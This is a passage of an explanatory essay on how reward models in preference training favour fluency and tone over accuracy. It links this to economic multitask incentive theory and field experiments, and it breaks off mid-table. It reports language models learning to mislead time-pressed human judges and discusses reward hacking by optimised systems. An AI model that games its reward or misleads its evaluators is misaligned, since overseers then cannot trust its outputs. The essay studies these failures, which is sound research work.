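# How rewarding measurable qualities of model outputs crowds out unmeasured ones

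## How a model is trained on preferences, and what the ratings leave out

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then adjust it to give more of the answers people like, a stage called preference-based fine-tuning. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. This works well for qualities people notice quickly, such as fluency or a friendly tone, but accuracy usually takes longer to judge.

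Suppose someone asks a chatbot when women in New Zealand won the vote in national elections. One answer is a warm, well-written paragraph about Kate Sheppard and the petitions she organised, which gives the year as 1902. The other answer is "1893." The short answer is right (1902 is when most Australian women got the vote). A rater has two minutes to pick the better answer and has more pairs waiting. A web search would show which year is right, but the rater has no particular reason to do one, since everything else in the paragraph is true.

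Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that contractors rating answers from Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. Google's guidelines told them that they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check". According to Android Authority, Google has said that such ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, so the case is better evidence of how raters work than of what any model learned from them.

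In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then planted errors in one of them. Three non-expert raters judged every pair. They called a tie 18% of the time. When they did choose, they picked the answer with the planted errors 23% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

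### From comparisons to a score

A pile of comparisons covers only the answers that somebody compared. To train a model, the developer needs a number for any answer the model might produce, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assumes that every answer to a question has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

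P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives a 50% chance that raters prefer A when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave these percentages the same.

The scores themselves come from a reward model. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, describe the usual construction: the developer takes a language model, gives it a new output that produces a single number, and trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For each pair the training procedure tries to make this quantity small:

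loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. It is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice, so minimizing it over the whole dataset means finding the scores under which the raters' choices are most likely.

If 70 out of 100 raters pick the paragraph in the New Zealand pair, the scores that fit best put the paragraph ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The reward model has worked correctly, reproducing the raters' judgement exactly, and so gives the wrong answer the higher score.

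In practice reward models reproduce raters' choices much less exactly than that. Lambert and Calandra put the models' accuracy at 60–75% at best on comparisons held back from training. Raters also often disagree with each other. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings for 1,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, and the new raters matched the original choice 59% of the time. The dataset's creators had reported only 63% agreement with their raters. Much of the reward models' error probably comes from disagreement that no model could predict.

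### From a score to a changed model

Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Researchers call this probability distribution a policy. Here, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the base policy, which is the model before preference training.

The developer could simply train π to get the highest reward possible. But the reward model is reliable, if at all, only on answers somewhat like those the raters compared, and an unrestrained search for high scores soon leaves that territory. So the standard objective charges for moving away from the base policy:

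expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It equals zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on answers that the base policy rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so a larger β means weaker optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective this way, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the inverse, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.

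The objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z is the number that makes the results add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, call the distribution on the right-hand side q. Substituting the definition of the KL divergence into the objective and collecting terms gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals q. Real training only approximates this solution, and Shapira and colleagues note that the common algorithms do so when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

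Suppose the base policy gives "1893." 80% of the time and the paragraph with the wrong year 20% of the time, and the paragraph scores 0.85 points higher, as before. With β = 1, training raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 37%. With β = 0.5 it becomes 58%, and with β = 0.25 it becomes 88%. The raters and the reward model are the same in all three cases; the developer only optimises harder as β falls. The result also depends heavily on the base policy. If it had given the wrong paragraph once in a thousand times, β = 0.5 would raise that to only about five in a thousand.

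The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had before training, however small β is. If the reward model gives the same high score to two versions of the Sheppard paragraph, one with the right year and one with the wrong year, training will make both more common without changing the ratio between them. So a reward that ignores accuracy does not by itself lower accuracy. Accuracy falls when the answers that score well for other reasons are also wrong more often.

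A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N, the system draws N answers from the base policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. In the New Zealand example, it returns the wrong paragraph whenever that paragraph is among the N draws, which happens 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N also reweights the base policy. If ties are rare, it multiplies an answer's base probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. Raising N therefore has roughly the same effect as raising 1/β in training, except that no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was.

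Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above so that β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula.

### How a quality goes unrewarded

Whichever method the developer uses, the raters' judgement reaches the model only through which answers score higher. A practical way to sort the qualities of an answer is therefore to change one, keep the others fixed, and see whether the reward changes. If it does, the quality is measured. A quality that people want but that has little or no effect on the reward is unmeasured. Crowding out is a fall in an unmeasured quality caused by rewarding a measured one.

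A quality can drop out of the reward at several points between the rater and the trained model, and the repair depends on where. Sometimes raters can't see it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a few hundred answers. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and they missed more of them when the answer had an assertive tone. Raters also miss things because they stop reading. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text of each pair of answers and had 300 participants uncover it with the mouse, which recorded what they read. The participants often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they went on to reject. The study found no sign that reading less made raters disagree more, but this is only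 mildly reassuring, because two raters who both stop before a mistake can still agree.

In other cases raters may see a flaw and not much mind. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in 900 answers and a different group to give the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors, and misstatements of what the request had said, lowered it much less. This could mean that raters care little about facts, or that some of the people giving overall scores never noticed the mistakes, since a different group had marked them. A developer has to test the raters directly to find out which.

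Finally, a reward model may fail to learn a quality that raters notice and care about. Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation exploits features that are easy to learn and that regularly won approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. A reward model can detect these from the text alone, but it needs historical information to judge whether 1893 or 1902 is the correct date. Its overall accuracy gives little warning of the problem, because it could predict 70% of choices from length and style alone if those decided most of the comparisons.

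In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish which outputs are correct, which raters approve under time pressure, and which receive high reward in training. They trained small models to answer questions and write programs, then gave human judges three minutes to assess each answer and ten to assess each program. After training, the judges approved the models' outputs more often, but the share of outputs that were correct barely rose.

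As of 2026, developers get some of their comparisons and scores from other language models, often working from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. Developers also still use human raters. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several had lost the work for having AI do it. A rating that a developer pays a person to give may therefore have come from a model.

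AI raters have the same kind of trouble, though not always with the same qualities, and what they catch depends heavily on how the developer sets them up. Findeis and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the pairs with planted errors. When simply prompted to pick the better text, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 77% for the human raters. Its accuracy rose to 78% with a longer prompt that included, among other things, an instruction to write its own answer first. With the simple prompt and a tool that checked facts by web search, its accuracy was 81%.

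Those were older models, but newer results show a similar pattern for other qualities. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Meta removed sections from published computer-science papers and had AI judges compare the experts' text with a model-written replacement. The judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard rubric, the judge scored the replacement higher every time. If the experts' sections were better, the rubric left out the qualities that made them better. Automatic checks such as unit tests for code don't depend on taste, but Wang and colleagues point out that they are also narrow, since a check on the final answer doesn't reward sound reasoning along the way.

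No rater in use, human or automatic, responds to everything people want from an answer. Employers have long had a similar problem with workers whose output they can only partly measure, and economists have had a formal theory of it since 1991. Developers of language models need to know when rewarding the visible qualities lowers the others, and what they can do about it.

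## The economic theory of paying for one task among several

Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and preferred a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this dispute to introduce a general model of paying for work that an employer can only partly measure. In their model, a fixed salary can be better even if the tests are perfectly accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

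Most earlier models gave the worker a single task. In these models, a bonus increased the worker's effort but also made her income depend partly on luck. They did not easily explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage. When the worker has two tasks, a bonus also affects how she divides her attention between them, which can be a reason not to offer one.

### The model

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. Here the principal is a school and the agent is a teacher, who puts effort t₁ into teaching basic skills and effort t₂ into encouraging her pupils' curiosity. These efforts are worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school. They also tire the teacher and take time she could have spent on other things, and C(t₁, t₂) is this private cost, measured in money.

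The school can't see either effort. The general model allows any number of tasks and any number of noisy signals about them, but in the teacher example the school has only one signal, the test score:

x = t₁ + ε

The error ε averages zero and has variance σ². It covers lucky guesses, a flu outbreak in exam week and so on. Nothing in x depends on t₂. The teacher's pay is linear in the score:

pay = s + a₁x

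Here s is a fixed salary and a₁ is the bonus for each extra point. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that a linear contract like this one is best when the agent can adjust her effort continuously and watch her results accumulate.

A teacher who dislikes risk values an uncertain income at less than its average. Under the model's assumptions the difference is ½ra₁²σ², where r measures how much she dislikes risk (it has nothing to do with the reward r of the previous section). When the school's expected gain and the teacher's are added together, the pay cancels out, since one side gives what the other receives. What remains is

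B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ra₁²σ²

The salary s only determines how the school and the teacher split this total. The school therefore does best by choosing the bonus that maximizes the total, given that the teacher will then choose the efforts that suit her best.

### The best bonus

In the formula for that bonus, B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for curiosity. C₁ and C₂ are the teacher's marginal costs, meaning the cost to her of one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₁ is the rate at which C₁ rises as she puts more effort into basic skills, and C₂₂ is the corresponding rate for curiosity. C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other.

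The teacher works on each task until a further unit costs her as much as it pays, so C₁ = a₁ for basic skills and C₂ = 0 for curiosity, which earns her nothing. She can still put effort into curiosity under the second condition, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers like this work up to a point and will do some of it without a financial incentive.

Now suppose that the school raises the bonus slightly. The teacher does more basic-skills work, by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for each unit of bonus. With each unit she adds there, C₂ goes up by C₁₂, and to bring it back to zero she changes her effort on curiosity by −C₁₂/C₂₂. At the best bonus, the school's net gain from these shifts exactly covers the teacher's extra cost and extra risk:

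B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ − a₁ = rσ²a₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for a₁ gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of a unit of basic-skills teaching minus the value of the curiosity it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus to allow for risk, and is larger when the test is noisier, the teacher dislikes risk more, or her effort responds less to money.

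Some numbers help. In every row below, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and B₁ = 1.

| C₁₂ | B₂ (value of curiosity) | rσ² (risk) | Best bonus a₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0 | any | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the two tasks are equally valuable and the test is perfect. The best contract pays a bonus of 0.5, which raises effort on basic skills by 0.67 and lowers effort on curiosity by 0.33. The school accepts crowding out some curiosity because it gains more from basic skills. If it instead paid the full value of basic skills, a bonus of 1, both shifts would double, and the total gain would be no greater than with no bonus.

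When curiosity is worth twice as much as basic skills, the best bonus is zero, because each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of curiosity, which is worth the same amount. A better test of basic skills wouldn't help, since the test in this row already has no error. When curiosity is worth three times as much, the formula gives a negative bonus, meaning a fine on high scores. That would be a strange policy, partly because a teacher can always get her pupils to do worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if agents can freely lower their measured performance, there are robust cases where it is best to offer no incentive for a useful, perfectly measured task.

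Noise, by contrast, lowers the bonus in the top row from 0.5 to 0.29. More noise would bring it closer to zero but could not make it negative.

The last two rows show how much depends on C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, because an hour of drilling leaves the teacher with less energy or time for everything else. If it is zero, B₂ drops out of the formula, and the school should ignore curiosity when it sets the bonus, however much it values curiosity. If it is negative, the tasks help each other. For example, a teacher who has prepared a good lesson on fractions may find it easier to answer pupils' odd questions about them. Rewarding test scores then also increases the work that nobody measures, and the bonus should be higher than the value of basic skills alone. So to tell whether rewarding one quality will harm another that is valuable but unmeasured, one has to know how the tasks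 interact in the agent's costs.

If they do compete, the school can encourage work on curiosity either by rewarding it or by making the alternative less attractive. It can't reward what it can't measure, which leaves lowering a₁. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider forbidding some competing activities and giving different tasks to different workers.)

### When a fixed wage is best

The formula applies when the agent does some of both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 concerns a harsher case, in which the agent has a single supply of attention and doesn't mind which task she gives it to, so her cost depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂).

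The paper's example is a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. The builder gives attention t₁ to speed and t₂ to care (the original paper numbers them the other way round). The job's value, B(t₁, t₂), rises with both, but a job done with no care is worth nothing however quickly it finishes, so B(t₁, 0) = 0. The builder takes enough satisfaction in her work to put in T > 0 hours without a bonus. Her cost of effort is lowest at T, and she needs extra pay only to go beyond it.

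Proposition 1 is that the best linear contract for this job is a fixed wage, and the proof takes the possible bonuses in turn.

Without a bonus, the builder works T hours and has no preference about how to split them, so the homeowner can ask for the best split. That split includes some care, so B is positive. The builder bears no risk, and the total gain is B − C(T).

Now suppose the bonus for speed is positive, even one cent. Moving an hour from care to speed raises the builder's pay and takes no extra effort, so she moves every hour. Care falls to zero and the job becomes worthless. The builder has still worked at least T hours and may bear some risk, so the total gain is at most −C(T), which is worse than before.

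The remaining case is a negative bonus, which charges the builder for speed. She then spends all T hours on care. But the homeowner could have asked for that under a fixed wage, so the charge is no improvement.

A fixed wage is best even if the builder is indifferent to risk and speed is measured without error.

This conclusion depends on two conditions. First, care must be essential. If a punctual, careless job were still worth most of its price, the homeowner might do better to pay for speed and accept the carelessness. Second, the builder must be willing to do some work without a bonus. If T were zero, the builder would do no work for a fixed wage, so a bonus would have no work to displace.

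Even with both conditions in place, the result of exactly zero depends on assuming that the builder can swap one task for the other at no cost. The formula in the previous section gave a bonus of 0.5 for tasks that only partly compete. In a footnote to their next result, on employees who use a firm's equipment, Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise note that with a more general quadratic cost function, the employee's commission need not be zero, though it is still smaller than an independent contractor's. The more robust conclusion is that competition from unmeasured work is a reason to weaken a bonus, and under some conditions to remove it.

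### When the measure only partly follows value

The teacher's test does not measure one of the tasks at all. Many measures instead respond to the right kind of work but by the wrong amounts. The economist George Baker analysed this less obvious fault in a model published in 1992, and Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss an earlier version of the model.

In Baker's model the agent sees what situation she is in before deciding how hard to work. The principal doesn't see the situation and pays a bonus b on some measure of performance. Let v be what a unit of effort adds to the principal's real gain in a given situation, and p what it adds to the measure. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, e²/2, the agent puts in effort b × p, so she works hardest where the measure responds most. The best bonus is then

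b = average of (v × p) / average of p²

Suppose a shop assistant earns commission on revenue and meets two kinds of customer equally often. An hour spent on the first kind adds 2 to profit, and an hour on the second adds nothing, because those customers buy only at a heavy discount. The best commission rate depends on how much revenue an hour adds with each kind. It is 1 if an hour adds 2 with the first kind and nothing with the second, 0.4 if it adds 0.5 with the first and 1.5 with the second, and zero if it adds nothing with the first and 2 with the second.

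In all of these cases, an hour of work adds an average of 1 to both revenue and profit. A measure can therefore be right on average and still not be worth paying a bonus on, if effort raises it mostly in situations where that effort adds little to profit. This result doesn't depend on risk. Nor does it require the assistant to have a second task in the ordinary sense, although Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the mathematics is the same, because choosing how hard to work in each situation amounts to dividing effort among several tasks.

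### Weak incentives inside firms

The economist Oliver Williamson had observed that firms usually give employees low-powered incentives, meaning rewards that respond weakly or not at all to measured performance, while independent contractors face much stronger ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by who owns the assets, such as the equipment, the shop or the customers' goodwill. An employee who earns a commission on output has a reason to neglect the firm's assets, whose value is hard to measure. A contractor who owns the assets already has a reason to look after them, so a strong reward for output is less likely to make her neglect them, and may even be needed to stop her from putting too much effort into them and too little into output.

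Fast-food chains fit this account quite well. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what remained, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. Studies of electronics firms likewise found that how hard it was to measure each salesperson's results best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents.

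This evidence is suggestive, but contracts differ for many reasons at once. Home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this could also be because homeowners keep changing the design, which would make the deadline meaningless. Experiments that randomly vary people's pay give a cleaner test.

### Experiments with factory workers

To test the theory, a researcher needs to measure a quality of the work that the employer doesn't. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this at five factories in Fujian, China, where 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and accessories for GPS devices. The factories counted what each worker produced but inspected at most 5% of it, and they didn't record whose work they inspected. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit in secret.

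After a baseline period of several hours, each worker did one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. A round usually lasted a day. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output, and came to roughly 40% of base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers got a letter encouraging them to work hard, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of the money.

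The bonus raised output by 16.2% compared with the letter alone. It also raised the defect rate by an estimated 72.4%, though from a low base. The average rate was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The difference between the letter and the bonus fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance in a comparison of simple averages. Output net of defects still rose. Whether the factories would want such a bonus depends on how much a faulty alarm costs them, which enters the formula through B₂.

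The letter raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and the researchers found no significant rise in defects in their main estimate, which compares each worker with herself. So these workers could speed up somewhat without getting sloppier, and much of the extra sloppiness under the bonus probably came from a change in what they focused on.

The effect also depended heavily on how the factory normally paid. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and defects by 97%. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each unit made, output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not rise significantly. In the version published in 2018, Hong, Hossain and colleagues also find a significant loss of quality only among the workers on a flat wage. The researchers suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their maximum speed, so a further bonus changed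 little. This is plausible, but the factories had set the type of wage themselves and made different products, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

Earlier experiments had mostly found little or no trade-off, and Hong and colleagues think much of the difference comes from how visible quality was. Hossain and List had tested a bonus for quantity at one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality the managers could see, and quality didn't suffer. When a journal paid its referees to submit reports sooner, the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, stayed the same, but their anonymous comments to authors got slightly shorter. A worker who expects to keep her job has reasons to protect any quality her boss notices, even if the contract doesn't mention it. The bonus formula leaves those reasons out unless one counts them among the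 agent's private costs.

Some results contradict the simple prediction that piece rates lower quality. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tried to reconcile the mixed evidence. An earlier version of their work had found that people on a piece rate produced better work than people on a flat wage. Al‐Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that this happens because workers don't know how well their employer can check on them. An employer who offers to pay by the piece looks able to catch bad work, so the workers take more care. If that is right, the effect should fade once workers learn that nobody is checking.

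### Experiments in farming and schools

Public services are a harder setting because much of the work is difficult to count. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (2026) reports an experiment in 131 sub-districts of Punjab, Pakistan, with government staff who advise farmers. One group earned bonuses based on activity that a phone app recorded. These staff did more, but mainly by revisiting the same farmers. In another group, supervisors decided the bonuses under light oversight from senior officials. Those supervisors scheduled more group trainings for farmers.

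The app-based bonus did not appear to make the visits themselves worse. *Incentivizing Frontline Workers and their Supervisors*, a 2024 draft by Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri on the same experiment, reports that group meetings became 13 to 14 minutes longer under every bonus scheme, including the app-based one. But meeting length is a crude measure of quality, and none of the schemes had a detectable effect on what farmers knew.

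Evidence from schools is also mixed. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which paying teachers for results improved the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. They cite another experiment, in fifty Houston public schools, in which financial rewards harmed other work among low-achieving pupils but not among high-achieving ones. According to the abstract of the Houston study, *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, a reward might also backfire because people who try harder may discover that they are less able than they thought and then give up.

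*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) is the closest test of the original teacher example. The study covered 234 private schools in Pakistan. In some, every teacher got a 5% raise. In others, raises ranged from 0 to 10%, depending on either the improvement in pupils' test results or a manager's rating of the teacher. Both variable schemes ranked teachers against colleagues at the same school and offered the same range of raises, so they differed mainly in what they rewarded.

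Test scores rose by about 0.09 standard deviations under both schemes, a small effect. The gains were about as large on material from the previous grade and on questions from outside tests. The school system's own exams never include either, so teachers had no reason to drill them, and the gains probably reflected real learning. But the two schemes changed classrooms differently. With test-based raises, teachers spent 0.76 minutes of each 20-minute observation on test preparation, compared with 0.14 minutes under the flat raise. Their lessons were also less friendly, with more yelling.

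The effect on qualities that the tests left out is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. On an overall index of social and emotional development, pupils whose teachers had test-based raises scored 0.05 standard deviations below pupils whose teachers had manager-rated raises. Neither group differed significantly from pupils whose teachers had flat raises. The gap between the first two groups came from love of learning and from whether pupils liked their school or wanted to leave it. Inquisitiveness, which is close to the curiosity that opponents of test-based pay worried about, did not differ significantly. Only about a sixth of the schools had test-based raises and another sixth had flat ones, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

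Andrabi and Brown also found evidence within the schools where managers' ratings decided raises. Managers had set each teacher's goals before anyone knew how the school would pay. Where those goals put more weight on test scores and then counted towards the raise, pupils' test scores rose and their social and emotional development got worse. The same kinds of goals had no money attached in the other schools, so these changes were an effect of what the managers chose to reward.

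On average, the managers seem to have considered enough of each teacher's job to raise test scores without the damage. They knew the teachers, sat in on their lessons several times a year and spent about a third of their working hours supervising staff. But Andrabi and Brown could not rule out that tying raises to the ratings given by the worst fifth of managers had no effect.

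## How far the theory carries over to language models

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions and employment contracts leave things out for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, and some things that matter are too hard to specify or check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI developers should learn from Holmstrom and Milgrom. In their example, a developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for accommodating other drivers. A strong reward for arriving quickly may make the car less cooperative, so a weaker one may be better. In some cases, they add, the developer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward entirely.

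The theory applies to language models only by analogy, and the analogy is incomplete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the case for a weaker bonus depends on C₁₂, which measures how much harder work on one task makes it for a person to work on another. A language model doesn't get tired, so writing a friendly sentence doesn't leave it with less energy for checking a date. If rewarding one quality harms another, it must do so in some other way.

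### Matching the parts

| Economic model | Nearest counterpart in training | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer | Developer | Well |
| Worker | Language model | Poorly: it has no prior interests that a contract must satisfy |
| Effort on each task | Amount of each quality in the answers | Partly: one answer can have more of several qualities at no extra cost |
| Measured output | Reward model's score | Partly: the score's errors often follow a pattern, while a worker's luck is random |
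| Bonus rate | Weight of a quality in the reward, divided by β | Well |
| Fixed salary | A constant added to every score | Poorly: the constant has no effect |
| Cost of effort | KL penalty | Partly: the developer chooses its size |
| Dislike of risk | None | Not at all |
| Willingness to work without a bonus | Habits of the base policy | Fairly well |

A salary persuades someone to take a job, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change the trained policy. It multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the normalising constant Z cancels. The counterpart of a fixed wage is to skip preference training and keep the base policy.

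The theory recommends weak bonuses because workers dislike uncertain income and because strong bonuses draw effort away from unmeasured work. Only the second reason carries over to language models, since a model needs no compensation for an uncertain income. Random mistakes by raters make the reward model less precise, but collecting more ratings reduces that problem.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss another difference, which is how people act when their contract omits something. A worker paid a fixed amount per box will walk around a vase in her path, because she expects a penalty, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A language model is somewhere in between. It learned from human writing, so it starts preference training with many habits that nobody put in the reward, including a fair amount of accuracy.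 These habits correspond to the builder's willingness to do careful work for a fixed wage, and a bad reward can damage them.

### What might be scarce

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker's private costs with a limit on what the world allows. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues an objective that includes only some of them. A constraint function C increases whenever any attribute increases and must not exceed zero, so the attributes draw on a shared resource. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

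Their Theorem 1 is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of these two and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. If it shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total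 rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. Optimising the incomplete objective beyond that point does harm, and the total falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

In this example the damage stops at 14 because no attribute can go below zero. Theorem 2 gives conditions for much worse results. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very far. The true value then eventually drops below any given level, whatever algorithm the machine uses. The theorem concerns optimisation taken to its limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from different assumptions and reach the related conclusion that a fixed objective that judges only outcomes tends to produce catastrophe when the system is extremely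 capable, while limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in its reward, are benign.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the machine can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, because gains on the objective are then real gains. A developer can't do this for a quality she can't measure. The KL penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages all changes, including improvements.

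The theory depends most on the assumption that the qualities draw on a shared resource, which is often false for language models. For example, replacing "1902" with "1893" in the paragraph about when women in New Zealand won the vote makes it accurate without making it longer, less fluent or less warm. The step in the proof of Theorem 1 fails here because making the paragraph less accurate frees no resource that could make it warmer.

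Other qualities compete for space. If an answer about a medicine can't exceed 100 words, 30 words of reassurance leave less room to describe side effects. Computation can be scarce too. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026), each copy of a language model has a budget of computing time and produces the output that maximises its reward within it. A bigger budget lets it produce more of everything, but doesn't change which mixtures of characteristics a reward can bring about. Rewards can't bring about some mixtures because the designer can only reward broad features.

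Network capacity is a less convincing candidate. A small model might have to give up one skill to learn another, but skills can also rely on the same parts of the network, and a model that reasons better may improve at many tasks.

Probability is always scarce, since the probabilities of all possible answers to a question must add up to one. This makes answers compete with each other, but it doesn't by itself imply that qualities compete. A single answer can be fluent, warm and accurate, and making such an answer more likely improves all three qualities on average.

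### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, keep the fixed budget and claim to prove that every optimised AI system will neglect the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover. In their model, an AI system divides a budget of effort B among N qualities. Effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns. The developer gives quality i a true weight wᵢ. The reward gives it a weight rᵢ, which is zero for an unmeasured quality. (This rᵢ is the weight of one quality and not the score of a whole answer.)

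The system then behaves as if it gave each quality this effective weight:

effective weight = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the system's behaviour that the reward drives, and the rest follows the developer's true wishes. Wang and Huang claim only that the system's behaviour fits this pattern, not that any system performs the calculation.

They define the distortion index Dᵢ as the effective weight divided by the true weight. For an unmeasured quality, Dᵢ is 1 − λ, its lowest possible value. Their Proposition 1 is that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they would under the developer's true weights, and get less if every quality gets some effort.

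The proof uses the fact that, at the best division of effort, one more unit of effort brings the same weighted gain, μ, on every quality, since otherwise the system could do better by moving some effort. Replace the true weights with the effective ones, and suppose that an unmeasured quality still gets at least as much effort as before. Its weight has been multiplied by 1 − λ and returns to effort diminish, so the new μ is at most 1 − λ times the old one. The weights of the measured qualities have shrunk by less, or have grown, so effort on each of them must have risen to bring its weighted gain down to the new μ. No unmeasured quality has lost effort either, because they all have the same index. Total effort then exceeds B, which is impossible.

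The table applies this to fluency, tone and accuracy. It assumes that quality grows with the logarithm of effort, so each quality's share of effort equals its share of the effective weights.

| | Fluency | Tone | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True weight (and best share of effort) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
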